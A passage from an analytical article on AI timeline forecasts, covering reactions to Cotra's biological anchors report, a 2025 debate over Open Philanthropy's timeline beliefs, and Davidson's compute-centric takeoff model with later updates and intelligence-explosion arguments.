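The report had a good reputation among forecasters outside Open Philanthropy. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) reviewed forecasts of transformative AI for Epoch AI and rated the report the best of the outside-view models. They found Cotra's the most compelling inside-view model.

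Eliezer Yudkowsky revived the argument about funding in late 2025. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) asked people to refute his belief that excessively long timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Yudkowsky had founded MIRI, which sought funding from Open Philanthropy. He regarded Cotra's median of about thirty years as typical of the organisation's thinking, and recalled that most leaders who disagreed with her expected an even longer wait. Open Philanthropy also conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, but he didn't think this helped. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within a week.

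One reply agreed that a median of about thirty years fairly summarized Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020. Its writer recalled that only Cotra's report gave that figure, while semi-informative priors gave a "significantly longer" wait and Davidson's later work on computation gave a significantly shorter one. But the writer doubted that these beliefs had changed the technical research Open Philanthropy funded, because people usually choose to act on the possibility that AGI comes early, in which case they have a better chance of making a difference. Another reply cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a 10% chance within twenty years was important to how highly he prioritized AI.

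The recollection about Davidson's report is right about the median. His central case gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, so its median lies well beyond this century. For decisions about the next fifteen years, the report was much closer to the others, with 8% by 2036 against Cotra's 18%. A funder would have reached the same conclusion from either report about whether early AGI was likely enough to prepare for, but very different conclusions about when to expect AGI. Yudkowsky's complaint is mainly about the expected date.

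Both sides in the discussion gave evidence, but the replies gave more about how grants were made, describing particular decisions that made sense only if AGI might come soon. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that an organisation can fund work on early AGI while other people conclude from its published median forecasts that there is plenty of time.

### Davidson's later model

Davidson soon turned to the evidence he had excluded. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he introduced a model of how quickly AI would go from doing some cognitive work to doing all of it. The accompanying report, published by Open Philanthropy, extends Cotra's biological anchors. It assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms then reduce the amount needed, while more spending and better chips increase the amount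 available.

The model's main addition to Cotra's is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over a growing share of the work of improving chips and algorithms, which brings the next systems sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year.

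The original model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Davidson's central semi-informative case had given AGI less than an 11% chance of arriving by then. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference shows how much a forecast can change once the forecaster is allowed to reason about computation and automation.

An outside analyst updated the model in early 2025. Effective training computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, was growing about twelvefold a year instead of the 2.5-fold in the original. This change alone brought the predicted date of full automation forward to late 2034. The analyst also assumed that the best systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which reduced the computation required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations. With both changes, the predicted date was late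 2028. The average across several scenarios was 2030.

The second change is much less well supported than the first. The analyst admitted that it was hard to measure what share of research AI could automate. The most aggressive scenario put full automation in 2026, but that year is almost over and it hasn't happened. The most conservative scenario still gives 2035, one year before the date Davidson used in 2021.

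Davidson's more recent work is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that such systems could create a runaway feedback loop in which better software produces still better software, without any new chips. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from November, he defended his view that a shortage of data wouldn't stop this loop. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model of Davidson's puts superintelligence about a year away if this kind of feedback loop occurs. This forecast doesn't estimate how likely the loop is.
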